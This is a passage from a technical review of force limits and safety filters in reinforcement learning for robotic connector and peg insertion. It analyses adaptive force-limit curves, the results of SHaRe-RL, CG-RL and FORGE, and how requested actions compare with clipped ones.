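L(f) = c + (30 − c) e^(−f/s),

where c is the floor that the limit approaches at high readings and s sets how quickly it falls. Choosing 5 N as the fixed point ties the two constants together, and the slope at that point is −(5 − c)/s.

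For this family of curves, the force settles only if the floor is at least about 3.1 N. Without a floor, s has to be 2.8 N and the slope is −1.79, so a force starting at 20 N would drop to almost zero, jump to almost 30 N and keep alternating. With a floor of 4 N, an illustrative value, s is 1.53 N and the slope is −0.65. The same 20 N push then gives readings of about 4.0, 5.9, 4.5, 5.3, 4.8 and 5.1 N, converging to 5 N.

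### Twenty pushes against a rigid stop

The researchers tested the 5 N limit by commanding 20 N against a rigid stop 20 times. The measured force came within 1 N of the limit after an average of 0.303 seconds. This is some of the most direct evidence that a limit on sustained force works on hardware.

The recurrence alone would settle much faster. The illustrative curve needs a few steps, which would take about 10 milliseconds if the controller updated its limit 500 times a second, as Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues' force controller did on a similar arm. The remaining time probably comes from the arm, the sensor and any filtering between them. The hand may also add to it by bouncing off the stop. While the hand is in the air, the force reading drops to zero and the limit returns to 30 N, so the controller can drive the hand into the stop again.

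A settling time also leaves out the peak before the force settles. With the 3 kg hand and the contact stiffness of 50,000 N/m used earlier, an approach at 0.33 m/s produces an impact force of about 129 N after 12 milliseconds. Cutting the commanded force to 5 N at the instant of contact would not prevent this, because the moving arm already has the energy. The high limit in free motion is useful because it permits fast approaches, so limiting the impact force requires a separate speed limit.

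Real connectors and fixtures also give way a little. While the hand sinks into a soft surface, the measured force lags behind the commanded force and the limit stays high for longer, so the hand can gather speed and overshoot. The fixed point is still 5 N, because the two forces match again once the hand stops, but the stability condition for a rigid stop no longer guarantees that the force reaches 5 N smoothly.

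The limit also depends on the force sensor. The researchers report noise of about ±2 N during insertion and found that brief peaks died out quickly. On the illustrative curve, a reading of 3 N at a true force of 5 N raises the limit to 7.7 N. A constant error is worse. If the sensor always read 2 N too low, the fixed point would move only to about 6 N, but the slope there would be −1.28, and the force would swing between about 4 and 11 N unless something smoothed the readings. If the sensor failed and returned zero, the limit would go back to the full 30 N while the robot was pressing on the part.

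### What the limit did for demonstrations

The strongest argument for an adaptive limit is that it slows the robot less than a fixed one. When people steered the robot with the adaptive limit, they inserted the connector in all 50 trials, taking 6.5 seconds on average. With the limit fixed at the 5 N contact value throughout, the average time rose to 8.7 seconds and the success rate fell to 78%.

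The slower approach explains the extra time but doesn't obviously explain the failures, because both versions allow the same sustained force. Only the adaptive limit permits brief forces above 5 N, which may help a connector past a sticking point. If so, part of the benefit comes from the peaks that the 0.303-second settling time leaves out.

The researchers also compared their adaptive limit with HIL-SERL-style limits during demonstrations. The adaptive limit gave 100% success and an average time of 4.5 seconds, against 90% and 5.2 seconds for the HIL-SERL-style limits. The comparison was small, and the gap in success rate amounts to one failed demonstration in ten. Even with 20 demonstrations for each limit, a difference of 20 successes to 18 would arise by chance about half the time. The adaptive limit took 6.5 seconds in the comparison with the fixed limit, so the two tests were apparently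 run under different conditions, and only the differences within each test are informative.

After training, the policy succeeded in 95% of trials and took 5.4 seconds. The human expert succeeded every time but took 6.5 seconds. The researchers credit the adaptive limits with improving learning efficiency as well as protecting the hardware. However, their experiments with weaker versions of the system removed the demonstrations, the human corrections, the camera images, or all prior knowledge at once, and none changed only the force limit. The claim about learning therefore rests on the faster and more reliable demonstrations, which plausibly help a policy that learns from them.

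### A policy that receives its force limit

SHaRe-RL sets its force limit in the controller, so an engineer who wants to allow 8 N for a sturdier connector changes the curve. *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, by Lin He and Min Deng, introduces CG-RL, which instead makes the permitted force an input to the policy, so a single policy can serve parts with different limits.

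In the simulation, a Franka Research 3 arm pushes a peg 30 mm into a bore tilted by about 17 degrees. A soft sleeve inside the bore supplies the resistance. Each attempt comes with two requirements, sampled independently of each other during training:

- The force limit, between 6.5 and 9.0 N, applies to the contact force along the axis of the bore. The policy receives this number.
- The gain set is the range of stiffness settings that the controller may use, such as 1,400 to 1,500. The policy does not receive it.

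The controller multiplies the gains by the arm's effective mass to get a stiffness in newtons per metre. For a 3 kg hand, the full gain range of 1,400 to 1,700 corresponds to roughly 4,200 to 5,100 N/m. A position error of 2 mm would produce about 8 to 10 N, which is at the upper end of the permitted forces.

A hand-designed motion carries the peg through alignment, first contact and insertion, and the policy adjusts it 60 times a second. The policy can shift the target by up to 0.5 mm along each axis and turn it by up to 0.75 degrees about each axis. These adjustments are offsets from the planned path, so they do not accumulate. The policy also requests a gain and chooses how fast the planned depth advances, from half to one and a half times the normal rate, so it can slow the advance but not stop it. If the peg jams, the policy can reduce the force only through these small offsets and a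 slightly lower gain.

The two limits work differently. He and Deng enforce the gain set in the controller, which makes violations impossible:

requested gain → clipped to the gain set → limited in how fast it may change → applied gain

If the policy requests 1,550 and the set is 1,400 to 1,500, the controller applies 1,500. The researchers call this clipping a projection. Nothing enforces the force limit, so the policy has to learn to stay below it from a reward that falls as the force nears the limit.

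### Counting only compliant insertions

He and Deng measure constraint-compliant success because an ordinary success rate would count an insertion that crushed the sleeve. An attempt counts only if the peg reaches its final depth and angle, the axial force stays within its limit at every simulation step, and the applied gain stays inside its allowed set. The controller guarantees the last condition, so only the other two can fail.

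The main experiment crossed three force limits with three gain sets and four levels of friction, for 36 combinations. Each trained policy attempted 32 insertions per combination. Attempts were paired across methods, with the same starting positions, limits and friction in the same order, so differences in luck should largely cancel. With five methods and five training runs or test blocks for each, this came to 28,800 attempts.

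The table gives the average results. The hard cases are those with a force limit of at most 7.5 N and a friction coefficient of at least 0.85.

| Method | Limits the policy receives | Compliant success | Compliant success, hard cases | All completed insertions | Average peak force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-RL | Force limit | 85.8% | 72.3% | 96.5% | 6.7 N |
| CG-RL without the force input | None | 82.4% | 66.6% | 95.1% | 6.8 N |
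| Different force penalty | Force limit and gain set | 73.6% | 51.3% | 93.8% | 6.9 N |
| Gain set as input | Gain set | 89.3% | 80.5% | 95.3% | 6.6 N |
| Fixed gain, no learning | None | 50.1% | 19.3% | 69.7% | 7.1 N |

CG-RL clearly beat the fixed controller and completed 96.5% of its insertions, but about 11% of those completed insertions exceeded the force limit at some point. None of the other learned methods differed significantly from CG-RL. The policy with the highest score never received the force limit and pressed gently in every case. Based on this table alone, giving the policy its force limit brought little or no benefit.

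### The request before the clip

He and Deng recorded each policy's raw action (its output before the controller changed it), the clipped command, and the resulting force to find out what the policies had learned. The raw action distinguishes a policy that has learned to respect a limit from one that relies on the clip. Success rates don't reveal this difference, because the robot moves the same way when the controller clips two different raw actions to the same value.

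CG-RL did not learn to choose gains within the permitted range and relied on the controller's clipping to keep the applied gain within it at all times. Its average request stayed close to 1,550 for every gain set, which is outside the permitted range for the lowest and highest sets. With those sets, the controller had to clip the request in most contact steps.

This happened despite a penalty on the distance between the requested and the clipped gain. A request 50 units outside the set lowered the reward by about 0.7 points per step, compared with at most 1 point for being far from the goal. The penalty probably had little effect because the policy did not receive the set. If the three sets are equally common, the single request that minimises the average penalty is exactly 1,550, halfway between the edges of the lowest and highest sets. The policy did receive the gain that the controller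 applied, so it could have partly inferred the set, but it shifted its requests only slightly.

Replacing the learned request with a constant 1,550 while keeping the clip barely changed the results, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Fixing the applied gain at the middle of each set lowered compliant success in the hard cases by about 14 percentage points. Much of what looked like learned gain selection therefore came from the clip.

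The requested speed, however, rose with the force limit. Across eleven limits from 6.5 to 9.0 N, CG-RL's raw advance action, on a scale from −1 to 1, increased by 0.282 per newton. Over the whole range, this adds about 0.35 to the speed multiplier, or roughly 5 mm/s at the normal rate of 15 mm/s. For the version without the force input, the slope was 0.0001 per newton.

That near-zero slope is weak evidence that the force-limit input matters. A trained network that does not receive the limit cannot respond to it, and nothing else in the simulation appears to depend on the limit, so the slope had to be zero apart from numerical noise. CG-RL's own slope is also partly a product of its reward, which includes a target speed that rises with the force limit. The result confirms that the policy used the input as the reward encouraged it to. The earlier result at the tightest limit is better evidence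 that the input matters, because CG-RL complied with that limit far more often than the version without the input.

At a limit of 5.5 N, outside the training range, compliant success fell to zero, though most insertions still finished. The raw advance action had continued to fall as the limit tightened, so the policy was still responding correctly. The peg could not go in reliably with so little force, at least with this motion and controller. Success rates alone would not have shown whether the policy was ignoring the limit.

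The same measurement would be useful for SHaRe-RL. Suppose two policies both press on a connector with 5 N and succeed equally often, but one requests 5 N while the other requests 20 N and is clipped to 5 N. If the sensor fails and reads zero, the limit rises to 30 N. The first policy then still applies 5 N, but the second applies 20 N. The earlier success rates would not have revealed this difference.

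Researchers outside manipulation have compared requested and filtered commands to track learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trains a planner for a drifting car and plots the path curvature it requests against the curvature that a safety filter allows. The filter changed the requests heavily in an early training episode but seldom needed to in a late one. The plots cover only three episodes, but they show how a planner's requests change as it learns to respect a limit.

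### Should the policy know its limit?

A limit outside the policy's inputs is easier to guarantee because the controller applies it at every step, even if training went badly. An engineer can also change it without retraining the policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without knowledge of the safety filter that corrects its actions can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the limits.

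The proof assumes a filter that always keeps the robot in a safe state, and it concerns performance after unlimited training. SHaRe-RL's limit does not meet the filter assumption for contact force, because impact peaks and sensor errors can cause the force to exceed the limit. In a finite training run, clipping also hides how far a request exceeds the limit, as it does when targets are clipped at the edge of a workspace.

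*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem for filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. It compared two ways of training with such a filter. The filter can be treated as part of the environment, so the policy learns its effects by trial and error, or built into the policy, so training can calculate how it changes each action. In principle, both approaches have the same best solution. In simulations with an algorithm that always outputs a single action, policies with the built-in filter often learned worse unless training included a penalty for the distance between the raw and corrected actions. Using the built-in filter also took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

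Penalizing the distance uses the raw-action measurement in training. The penalty generally improved results on tasks where safe behaviour also performs well, such as balancing a pendulum. In a navigation task where the best path ran close to obstacles, it slightly reduced the performance of one of the two algorithms. Inserting a tight connector is probably more like the navigation task, because the policy often has to work near the force limit, and too large a penalty could teach it to press too lightly.

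A policy can learn from a limit that is not among its inputs, as long as it experiences the limit's consequences. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a simple touchdown game with a safety filter that overrides dangerous actions, and the policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. The same filter stays in place after training, which is important for any policy trained with a limit on its actions, because its raw actions may be acceptable only after the filter corrects them.

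The main reason to give the policy its force limit is that it can then slow down before it touches a fragile part, which reduces the impact peak, and use the extra force that a sturdier part allows. A clip on the commanded force acts only once the command is too large. CG-RL used the extra force, but its peak force rose along with the limit, which is useful if the limit is right and harmful if someone sets it too high.

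Noseworthy and colleagues tested this approach on a real arm before CG-RL. During training, their FORGE policies receive a random force threshold and a penalty for exceeding it. At deployment, an engineer sets the threshold to suit the part. With an 8 mm peg and up to 5 mm of error in the estimated hole position, the policy succeeded in 84% of 45 trials, with an average peak force of 12.8 N. A version without force readings succeeded in 82%, with a peak of 14.2 N. A version trained without the penalty peaked at 11.9 N on a soft controller setting, but succeeded in only 64%. The force input and the penalty therefore seem to have improved the balance between force and success more than they lowered the peak.

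The threshold can also adjust automatically. Noseworthy and colleagues start at 7.5 N and raise it if an attempt runs out of time before the policy predicts success. This allowed the robot to insert a snap-fit connector that needs about 15 N. But attempts also fail when the connector is misaligned, and the procedure would then allow more force, so it needs an upper limit that failed attempts cannot raise.

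FORGE has such a bound in its controller, which clips the target to a maximum distance from the hand. In training, this caps the force the controller can command at a value between 6.4 and 20 N. The policy does not receive this value and has to judge from the measured force how strongly its commands act. A similar clip would suit CG-RL, which enforces the gain but not the force. An engineer could give the policy a limit of 7.5 N and clip the commanded force at 9 N. A policy that had learned its limit would rarely reach the clip, so any clipped command in the log would suggest that the policy had failed to keep to its limit. The clip would still protect the part from a sustained push above 9 N.
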